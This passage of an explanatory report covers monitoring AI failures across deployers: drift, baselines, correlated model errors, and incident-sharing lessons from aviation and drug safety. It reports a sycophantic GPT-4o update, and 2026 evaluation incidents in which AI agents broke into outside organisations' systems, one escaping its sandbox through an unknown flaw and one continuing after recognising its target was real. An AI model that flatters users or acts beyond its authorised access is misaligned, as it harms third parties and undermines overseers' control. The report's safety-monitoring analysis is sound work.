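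On September 30, 2025, the FDA published *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, a notice asking the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, with comments due by December 1 (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). It wanted practical methods for detecting drift, a loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or clinical practice change. The topics included which measures to use, where to get the data, what should trigger a response and how people interact with the AI (In Compliance Magazine, *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The sepsis model and the radiology registry raise much the same questions. The notice did not commit the FDA to anything, and the agency said in it that it was not setting out expectations for manufacturers, even proposed ones.

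The profession has since taken the more concrete step. At its 2026 annual meeting, the ACR approved a practice standard written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Under the standard, imaging departments should keep an inventory of their AI tools and versions, test each tool locally before using it, watch for drift, and decide in advance when to stop using a tool. The ACR also expects departments that want its recognition for responsible use of AI to contribute to Assess-AI.

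Government policy may be moving away from disclosure. Babic and colleagues had suggested that the FDA copy a federal health department rule requiring "model cards", labels that describe how developers built and tested certain AI tools in health records. In April 2026, Santoro reported that the department was proposing to drop the requirement. He also wrote that no major regulator had yet established a way to turn counts of AI-related harm in health care into rates.

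Babic and colleagues' other main proposal is that manufacturers report to the FDA every three months with information that MAUDE does not collect. The reports would cover any substantial change in a product's training data or conditions of use, and would include updated performance figures and checks that similar patients get similar results. Manufacturers could report changes in the training data themselves, but they would depend on hospitals for the rest, since hospitals know which patients the product is used on and what happened to them.

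## Failures with a common source: a shared model, a shared contractor

Funnel plots, implant registries and the radiologists' national concordance rate all compare an organisation or product with others like it, so they miss a fault that affects the whole group at once. Common-cause failures are failures at several organisations that arise from one shared component, supplier or update. AI deployers are especially vulnerable to them because many run the same model, and its developer can change it for all of them overnight.

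### When every deployer gets worse together

Suppose three deployers run the same model, and an update doubles the failures at each of them.

| | Deployer F | Deployer G | Deployer H | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Failures before the update | 110 | 45 | 15 | 170 |
| Failures after the update | 220 | 90 | 30 | 340 |
| O/E against the current average, before | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
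| O/E against the current average, after | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| O/E against the earlier average, after | 2.20 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

The average doubles along with the failures, so every deployer's ratio to the average stays the same. The doubling appears only when the analyst calculates expected failures from the rates before the update, as in the last row. A CUSUM would need the same fixed baseline to detect it.

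If the update reaches only deployers that together handle half of all tasks, the average rises by half. An affected deployer that was previously average then has a ratio of 1.33, and an unaffected one has 0.67. The unaffected deployers seem to have improved, although they have not changed.

Comparing failures with a fixed baseline also picks up anything else that has changed since the baseline period. If deployers take on harder tasks or inspect more of their output, recorded failures rise even though the model is the same. Continually updating the baseline doesn't solve the problem, because it hides slow declines in performance. If failures grow by 3% a month, each month's count is only 1.03 times the previous month's, but after a year failures are 43% higher.

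Comparison with an earlier baseline can't reveal a fault that has been there from the start. Detecting one requires a comparison with something outside the group, as when IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers. A developer could also run the same set of tasks with known answers through its system every week. This keeps exposure, difficulty and the chance that a failure is reported constant, but it detects only the kinds of failure that someone thought to test for.

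### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, got past the company's checks for this reason. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who then tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly identified flattery, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The company trusted the test results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

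An A/B test compares two versions over the same period, so it can detect a fault that will later reach everyone. But the test of this update used the wrong outcome, relying on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. People may well rate flattering answers higher, and the update had added those ratings to the signals that trained the model. Compared with a fixed baseline of user ratings, the update might have looked like an improvement.

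OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users were remarking on the excessive praise by the weekend, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

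Five days is quick compared with the three years it took to recall the ASR hip, but flattery is obvious in a single conversation. Users would have been far less likely to notice a rare error whose rate rose from 10 to 20 per 100,000 answers.

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The company later admitted that it had included too little in its release notes. Staff at organisations that used ChatGPT could notice the new tone, but they had no easy way to know that the model had changed or that other organisations had the same problem. OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, not the products that other businesses build on GPT-4o. Such a business would need the exact model version for every request to find out whether it had received the update. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations.

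### Deployers that switch at different times

If some deployers receive an update before others, those still on the old version indicate what would have happened without it.

| Failures per 100,000 uses | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers that switched to the new version | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| Deployers that stayed on the old version | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

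**effect of the update = change among switchers − change among the others**

The analyst attributes 20 of the switchers' 30 failures to the update. If failures on the old version had risen to 15 over the same period, perhaps because a news story prompted more reports, the estimate would fall to 15. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Measuring rare failures takes a lot of data. With 100,000 uses in each group and period, the 95% interval around the estimate of 20 runs from about 5 to 35, accounting only for chance. With a million uses, it narrows to between 15 and 25. Few deployers could reach that volume alone, which is another reason to pool records.

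The method assumes that failures in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. It also assumes that the analyst knows who was running which version, and that the update did not change how likely people were to report a failure. In each row below, the update really adds 20 failures per 100,000 uses, but the analyst estimates a different number.

| What goes wrong | Switchers | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
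|---|---|---|---|
| A silent update reaches a third of the deployers recorded as using the old version | 10 to 30 | 10 to 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Switchers watch the new version more closely and catch twice as large a share of failures as before | 10 to 60 | 10 to 10 | 50 |
| Switchers take on harder tasks at the same time, which alone would add 10 failures | 10 to 40 | 10 to 10 | 30 |
| The comparison group switched earlier, and its failures are still growing | 10 to 30 | 30 to 40 | 10 |

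If a silent update reaches every deployer at once, the estimate drops to zero and the analyst must again rely on a fixed baseline.

When deployers choose when to switch, their timing can distort comparisons of failures before and after an update. A deployer may switch because it has just had a bad month. Suppose it usually has 10 failures a month but by chance had 20 just before switching, and would have returned to 10 without the update. If the new version adds 10 failures a month, the count stays at 20 and the update seems harmless. Cautious deployers may also switch last, and they may differ from early switchers in the quality of their logs and the tasks they accept.

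A developer can avoid this selection by assigning switching dates at random, but it would have to keep the old version running long enough to collect the data, which may be undesirable if the update fixes a security flaw. Withdrawing the update provides a second test, because failures that the new version caused should become less frequent when the old one returns.

The estimate also depends on the groups' starting rates. Suppose the switchers go from 10 failures to 30 while the others go from 20 to 40. Both groups have gained 20 failures, so the formula gives an effect of zero. But if whatever affected the comparison group doubles failures everywhere, the switchers would have reached only 20 without the update, and 10 of their failures are due to it. Randomly assigned dates would also help with this, because the two groups would probably start at similar rates.

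OpenAI rolled back its ChatGPT update for free users overnight and for paying users later the same day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The gap of a few hours is too short to compare rare failures in most products, and free and paying users may ask for different things.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Using a second supplier protects a deployer from one developer's bad update. It gives less protection against mistakes that rival models share.

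*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured shared mistakes using an audit of commercial AI services from 2020 to 2022. The services, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, recognised spoken commands, identified emotions in faces, or judged whether a text was positive or negative. Three competing services processed each of eleven datasets, and the researchers counted the items that all three got wrong, which they call systemic failures. If the services failed independently, the share of these items would be the product of the three error rates.

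| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| FER+ (faces) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| IMDB (text) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1% |

Updates rarely corrected systemic failures, where all three services got an item wrong. When one service improved, these failures made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected but only about 10% of those it did correct. On one set of Chinese reviews, the error rate of Amazon's service fell over a year, but the number of systemic failures stayed the same because the service corrected 78 and created 78 new ones.

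Some items are harder than others, so services would fail together even if they had nothing in common. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could explain their results if about a quarter of items were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. They thought this extreme, but other evidence from the same study makes difficulty a plausible partial explanation. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' mistakes coincided even more than those of two AI models. On the images that both dermatologists judged correctly, the models failed together about as often as expected by chance. But difficulty for people does not fully explain the models' shared failures. The models failed together most on the darkest skin, at 8.2 percentage points above the rate expected by chance, compared with 1.5 points below it on the lightest, while the dermatologists showed no such pattern.

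Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 13% | 33% |

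On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement between models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. A deployer that picks the two best models from different companies may therefore see more shared errors than it expects.

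Two models can also be closely related without their names showing it. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An analyst who treated the two models as independent would be badly misled, although the agreement does not prove that they share a component.

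Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants for the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, all would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interview.

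Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% is not a count of mistakes. It also covers only interviews, not hiring. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person and each person could take one job, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm throughout a sector raises the risk that someone is shut out everywhere. For monitoring, the relevant result is that failures at different firms are far from independent even when the firms use different models.

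Newer studies agree that different models' mistakes coincide, but they differ on why. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions. It puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests 15 small models on estimating quantities for 529 items and reports a correlation of 0.59 between single answers from different models.

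A standard formula translates such correlations into a number of independent opinions. If *n* answers have the same variance and an average correlation of *r*, then

**effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]**

Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above 1.7.

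Kim and colleagues found that shared architecture mattered, but in the newer study of small models, those of the same family were not detectably more alike than others. The newer study included only 15 models, so it could easily have missed a difference of the size Kim and colleagues measured.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which models would fail together. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and used compression to measure how similar the answers' patterns were, because texts with similar patterns take less space when compressed together. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, using a kappa (a measure of agreement) adjusted for wrong answers that most models tend to give. Kappa averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086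 for the least similar. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139).

A deployer could use this method to choose a backup model without knowing how either developer trained its product. But the relationship is modest, and even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than they would by chance.

### Difficulty hides a shared fault

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement is surprising. The study shares an author, Nikhil Garg, with the one by Kim and colleagues and uses the same two leaderboards. The earlier baseline ignored that some questions are harder than others. Jo and colleagues fitted a model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. With this model as the baseline, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some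 pairs it became slightly negative.

They then found a reason to distrust the lower figures. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share training data and architecture, the models seemed almost unrelated. The statistical model had estimated each question's difficulty from those models' answers alone, so it classed any question they all got wrong as hard. As they added models from other companies, some of which could answer those questions, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared.

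The same thing happens when an analyst calculates expected failures from the current average across deployers that all run the same model. If an update makes the model bad at reading tables, they all fail on tables, and a risk model fitted to this month's data will overestimate the difficulty of tables, so every O/E ratio stays near 1. To prevent this, the analyst should estimate difficulty from data collected before the update, from people's performance, or from a varied set of models.

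Toups and colleagues point out that a person whom every service fails is no better or worse off if the cause is a difficult case or a common fault. The fix, however, depends on the cause. A blurred photograph needs retaking, while a gap in training data that several developers use needs filling.

Shared mistakes also weaken automated checking, which may be the only affordable way to inspect enough output for rare failures. Kim and colleagues found that when one language model graded others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it would have given the same ones. Suppose a system fails on 1,000 tasks, and the checker makes the same mistake on 300 of them. If it misses all 300 and catches 90% of the other 700, it will miss 370 failures, rather than the 100 it would miss if it caught 90% of them all. If every deployer uses the same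 system and checker, all of them will undercount by the same proportion, and comparing their counts will not reveal the error. To find the missed failures, people need to check a sample of the answers that the checker passed.

### The laboratory incidents of 2026

In 2026, during tests of AI agents' hacking skills at several laboratories, the agents broke into the systems of real outside organisations. These were not customer deployments, and OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that their released products have, so the incidents can't indicate how often customers' systems fail. But most of the incidents had a common source.

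The common source was Irregular, a contractor that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar cases in early August (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*). Google disclosed one in September, and Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

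The incident at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, had a different cause. OpenAI (2026) said that its agents had used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the company's test environment. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the dates of the break-in, based on Hugging Face's account, and Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026) gives the date Hugging Face disclosed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes another Anthropic case in which a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

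| Test | Event | Who noticed first | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test, which reached Hugging Face | July 9 to 13 | Hugging Face stopped it on July 13, and OpenAI's security team also detected it | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 |
| Anthropic with Irregular, three incidents | From April | Anthropic, July 23 to 24 | July 30 |
| OpenAI with Irregular | May, according to Constantin | Irregular notified the companies in late July | August 4 |
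| Meta with Irregular | May, according to Constantin | Irregular told Meta | August 5 |
| Google with Irregular | May | Irregular told Google in late July | September 18 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | September |

Constantin places all the Irregular incidents in May, but Anthropic traces its earliest to April. Anthropic's dates also rule out the suggestion in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* that Google's may have been the first.

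Constantin argues that one badly configured test environment is a supplier-management problem, whereas four laboratories independently losing control of their models would be a problem with the models' capabilities. The shared environment explains why four companies had the same trouble at about the same time, but it doesn't fully explain what the agents did next. One of Anthropic's models recognised that its target was real and carried on, a second persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and a third stopped. Google said its model stopped in all three of its cases.

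In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both poor operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The same post describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute intentionally gave one of the same models internet access, and that model also took unauthorised actions. Similar trouble with a different tester and no misconfiguration is evidence that the model contributed, just as seeing the same product with different users helps separate the product's effects from the users'. We can't tell from these few cases how much the model contributed, because nobody has published comparable counts of the tests that went well.

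Irregular told reporters that Google's case was not "a materially separate incident", though it had an obvious interest in the cases being counted as one fault rather than four. Grouping the cases makes sense for finding the cause, but not for calculating a rate. Anthropic's figures give a rough rate of about 4 per 100,000 test runs, since the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in its first review.

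### What a shared log would have shown sooner

A public report about an unrelated fault led to the discovery of the common fault, which affected four companies. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. This prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests on July 23, and by July 24 it had found its three incidents. It told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular notified the other companies before the end of the month. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular had known about the misconfiguration until that review.

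A shared log of known incidents would not have helped before July, because nobody had anything to enter in it. Anthropic had generally run automated checks on only a sample of its outside testers' transcripts after the fact. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and the check would still have had to recognise the problem. Two of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not noticed anything either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account.

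A log of test conditions could have exposed the error much earlier. For every run, it would record the contractor, the version of the test environment, whether the environment was supposed to be online, and whether any traffic actually left it. The last item would have to come from network records, because a log based on what each party believed would have listed "no internet access" for every run and missed the error. Measured traffic could have revealed the mismatch at the first affected test, in April or earlier. Nobody would have needed to identify a break-in, and the laboratories would not have needed to share anything about their models. Irregular worked with all four companies, so it could have kept most of this record itself.

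After July 24, a shared log would have saved the laboratories only days, since Irregular notified them quickly. The public would have gained more, because Google's disclosure came seven weeks after Anthropic's, and for part of that time the cases looked like separate failures of different companies' models. If the public incident databases had included a field for the contractor, readers could have grouped the cases by early August.

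Fixing the shared component also protects more companies than fixing one laboratory's tests. Anthropic now requires its outside testers to verify that the environment is closed before every evaluation, to give the model explicit limits and to monitor runs as they happen. These rules cover only tests of Anthropic's models, while a correction at Irregular would help all its clients. Irregular said it was preparing a paper on safe testing.

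The Hugging Face case had earlier warning signs, but they were inside OpenAI. Its technical report lists unexpected behaviour by its agents in May and an outage they caused in early July, both involving the software through which they later escaped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the delay. METR and Redwood Research, the independent groups that analysed the incident, did not investigate the May events because OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

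Other laboratories could have checked their own test environments in May if OpenAI had shared what it saw then. A log limited to incidents with outside victims would have excluded that report, so it would also need to include near misses and odd behaviour.

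## Airlines and health insurers: how competitors pool safety data

US aviation's system for sharing near misses grew out of one that an airline didn't share with others. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too low on the approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United told only its own staff. In December, TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both events in the history of its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

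The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines and runs air traffic control, started a reporting programme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA could fine pilots or suspend their licences, and the airline pilots' union told it that "you cannot be the recipient of the information". The union proposed that NASA, the space agency, collect the reports instead, since it had no power over pilots.

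The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can send it reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may call the reporter with questions. NASA removes everything that identifies the reporter, returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.

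People who file reports have two legal protections. A federal rule quoted by NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations by people with no violation in the previous five years.

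By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts, but it has no authority to correct hazards itself. Like the AI incident databases, ASRS doesn't record the total number of operations, so it can't be used to calculate failure rates.

### What leaves the airline

Airlines also run their own programmes. In one, pilots report mistakes to a committee with members from the airline, the union and the FAA. In another, called flight operations quality assurance, the airline copies data from its aircraft's recorders and searches for events such as unstable landings or collision warnings. This catches events that no pilot reported. Federal rules bar the FAA from using data from an approved programme of this kind in enforcement actions, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

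Since 2007, airlines have been able to pool these records through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a voluntary partnership between the industry and the government. MITRE, the non-profit that pooled the carmakers' mileage, receives the data, removes identifying details and combines them with radar, weather and airport records. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

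| Party | What it sees |
|---|---|
| An airline | Its own records, and the pool's average on each measure |
| MITRE | The records that every participant submits |
| The FAA | Joint analyses and trends, but not another participant's data directly |
| Accident investigators | Summaries of the protected reports, without names |

An airline might learn that it has 22 unstable approaches per 10,000 flights and that the average is 15, but it can't see the rate of any other named airline. Participants own the data they submit, and ASIAS permits its use only for safety problems that affect the whole system, never for punishment. The data therefore can't be used to rank airlines the way hospitals are ranked. An airline that wants to know how a rival solved a problem can ask at InfoShare, an invitation-only meeting where companies describe their own incidents.

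An intermediary has to earn the trust of the organizations that share data with it. MITRE had worked with the FAA for decades, but it says it still had to show the partners that it could protect their data and keep them anonymous. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2017) called MITRE a trusted third party that reassures operators with privacy concerns.

According to ASIAS, its analysis of terrain warnings led an industry and government safety team to adopt three new measures in 2009. In 2007, the year ASIAS began, the team had already reported an 83% fall in the rate of fatal airline accidents, so ASIAS can't have caused that fall.

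### Sentinel: running the same query at every insurer

The FDA studies the safety of drugs and vaccines through a different arrangement, the Sentinel system, in which health insurers and other data partners keep their records in-house. Each partner converts a copy of its data to a common format, so that a prescription or a hospital stay is recorded the same way in every copy. A coordinating centre led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute writes a program to answer the FDA's question. Each partner runs the program on its own computers, checks the output and returns totals.

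Take an invented query about how many new users of drugs X and Y went to hospital with bleeding within 90 days.

| | New users of X | Bleeds | New users of Y | Bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1 | 20,000 | 30 | 40,000 | 40 |
| Insurer 2 | 8,000 | 13 | 15,000 | 14 |
| Insurer 3 | 2,000 | 2 | 5,000 | 6 |
| All three | 30,000 | 45 | 60,000 | 60 |

The pooled rate is 1.5 per thousand for X and 1.0 for Y, a ratio of 1.5 with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 2.21. No single insurer's data would rule out a ratio of 1. Twelve numbers were enough to find the excess, and no patient's record left an insurer. A real study would also adjust for differences between the patients, which the program can do at each insurer.

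Insurers' records include patients who had no trouble, so the FDA can use Sentinel to calculate how often a problem occurs, which it can't do from spontaneous reports alone. After dabigatran, a blood thinner, came on the market in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. A query to Sentinel's pilot version found that new users of dabigatran did not seem to bleed more often than new users of warfarin, the older drug. Doctors may have been more inclined to report bleeding with a new product. But that first comparison did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients, and a later study of Medicare patients found more stomach and intestinal bleeding with dabigatran, but fewer strokes.

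Insurance claims have gaps too. They record what someone billed for, which may not be what the patient had, and a patient who changes insurer can drop out of the data. When a result looks odd, the FDA cannot open the records itself, so it has to send another query or ask the partners to check medical charts.

AI deployers could work the same way if they agreed on a format for their logs. A coordinating body could ask each deployer how many tasks of a given type it ran on a given model version and how many failed. The four health systems that tested Epic's sepsis model did something similar on a small scale.

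### Why a firm might keep quiet

A crash at one airline scares passengers away from every airline, and a fault in a shared procedure can kill any airline's passengers. All airlines therefore gain when one reveals a hazard, but that airline bears the bad publicity and the risk of penalties. Tesla gave a similar reason for withholding its crash narratives.

Suppose airlines A and B have each discovered a different hazard. Each disclosure adds 2 to both airlines' payoffs and subtracts 3 from the discloser's. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

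| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A withholds | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A is better off by 1 if it withholds, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both withhold and get 0, although both would get 1 if they shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which goodwill alone is unlikely to solve but changing the rules can. The next table gives A's payoffs, and B's are symmetric.

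| Rule | Both share | Only B shares | Only A shares | Neither shares | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | Neither shares |
| Immunity cuts the cost of disclosure to 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Both share |
| Withholding carries an expected penalty of 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Both share |
| Only contributors see the pool | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Both share, or neither does |

Immunity works here because it lets a firm gain more than it loses by disclosing. But it protects the firm only from the regulator, so if most of the harm from disclosure would come from customers or newspapers, the firm also needs confidentiality.

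A duty to report works only if someone catches the firms that ignore it. The expected penalty of 2 in the table comes from a fine of 10 and a one-in-five chance of detection. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected penalty falls to 0.5, and firms again do better by withholding.

Restricting access to contributors does not guarantee that companies will join. A should join if it expects B to join and stay out otherwise, so a new pool needs founding members who believe the others will join. Business-jet operators began joining ASIAS in numbers only after seeing it work for the airlines, and those recruiting them credited groundwork on pooling flight data laid about 15 years earlier (AeroSafety World (2015)). The table also leaves out the harm exclusion can do. An excluded airline may have a crash because it never heard about a hazard, and that would frighten the contributors' passengers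 too.

Insurers in Sentinel face a much milder version of this problem. They report problems with drug companies' products, so reporting doesn't embarrass them, and the FDA pays for the work. Their main worries are patients' privacy and commercial data. An AI deployer resembles an insurer, and may be glad to report a failure, if a developer's update caused it, but resembles an airline if its own badly written instructions did. Often it won't know the cause until someone has pooled the reports. Competition law also limits what rivals may tell each other, whatever their incentives.

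### Adding up counts that nobody reveals

MITRE sees each airline's data, and Sentinel's coordinating centre sees each insurer's totals. Firms that would not trust anyone with even their own totals can use additive secret sharing, which computes a sum without revealing the individual numbers.

Suppose firms A, B and C had 4, 9 and 2 failures. They agree to keep only the last two digits of any sum, so 115 becomes 15. Each firm splits its count into three shares. It picks two at random from 0 to 99 and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other firms.

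| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count of 4 | 37 | 85 | 82 | 04 |
| B's count of 9 | 61 | 20 | 28 | 09 |
| C's count of 2 | 15 | 48 | 39 | 02 |
| Subtotal, last two digits | 13 | 53 | 49 | 15 |

Each firm adds up the shares it holds and announces only the subtotal. The three subtotals add up to 115, and the last two digits give the correct total of 15 (4 + 9 + 2). The only share firm A received from B is 61, which would be equally likely if B's count were 0 or 90. The method needs a range larger than any possible total, so real systems use far more than two digits.

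The total itself still reveals some information. A knows that B and C had 11 failures between them. If A and C share their counts, they can subtract both from the total and find that B had 9. With only two contributors, each can find the other's count without help. If A and B alone computed a total of 13, A would subtract its 4 and know that B had 9. No encryption can prevent this, because A needs only the total and its own count. A total of zero also reveals every firm's count, however many firms there are. If a fourth firm joins and the total for the same period rises from 15 to 21, everyone knows that the newcomer had 6.

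One defence is to add random noise before publishing. Differential privacy, the standard way of doing this, has a parameter ε that limits how much the result can reveal. Adding or removing one failure may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 when ε is 0.5. For a simple count, noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical distribution with a sharp peak at zero) achieves this, with

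**standard deviation = √2 / ε**

At ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. If the true count is 4, the published figure has a 95% chance of falling between −2 and 10, and about a 7% chance of being zero or less. The same noise would hardly matter for a count of 400, so it mostly distorts the figures for small deployers and rare failures, where pooling is most needed.

This amount of noise protects a single failure, such as one patient's record, but not a company's whole record. Hiding whether a company had no failures or ten would require ten times as much noise, with a standard deviation of 28, which would make the pooled total of 15 meaningless too. Repeated releases also weaken the protection. If the same count of 4 were released every month with fresh noise, the average of twelve releases would have a standard deviation of only 0.8.

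Firms get a more accurate total if they combine noise with secret sharing. If 100 firms each add noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 to their own counts, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 28. If they instead use secret sharing to compute the total and add noise once, the standard deviation is only 2.8.

Employers in Boston have used this kind of computation to study pay. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure the city's wage gap between men and women, but employers did not want to hand over their payroll data. Computer scientists at Boston University built software that split each employer's data into random-looking parts, so that the study could recover the combined totals without revealing any one company's data. The arithmetic is simple enough to run in a web browser. The project shows that organisations with no interest in cryptography will use it when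 it resolves their lawyers' objections.

The software cannot check whether a number is true. If B enters 0 instead of 9, the total comes out as 6, and only B knows why or can work out the true total. The software can reject impossible values, such as a negative count, but checking a plausible value requires auditing B's logs before B splits the number.

Even when every firm is honest, the total can be misleading if they define failures differently. If A counts every wrong answer and C counts only those that harmed a customer, the total of 15 mixes two different measures. In an ordinary pool, an analyst might notice that C's rate was suspiciously low and call to ask why. Here the analyst never sees C's rate, so the firms have to agree on definitions and test them on sample cases before computing anything. The total also doesn't show whether the 15 failures were spread evenly or all happened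 at one firm. More elaborate secret computations could test whether any firm lies outside a funnel plot's limits, but the firms would first have to agree on who would be told the result.

### The collision near Reagan National

On the evening of January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet belonged to PSA Airlines, a member of ASIAS, and was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran down the river beneath the approach to that runway. A helicopter flying along the east bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

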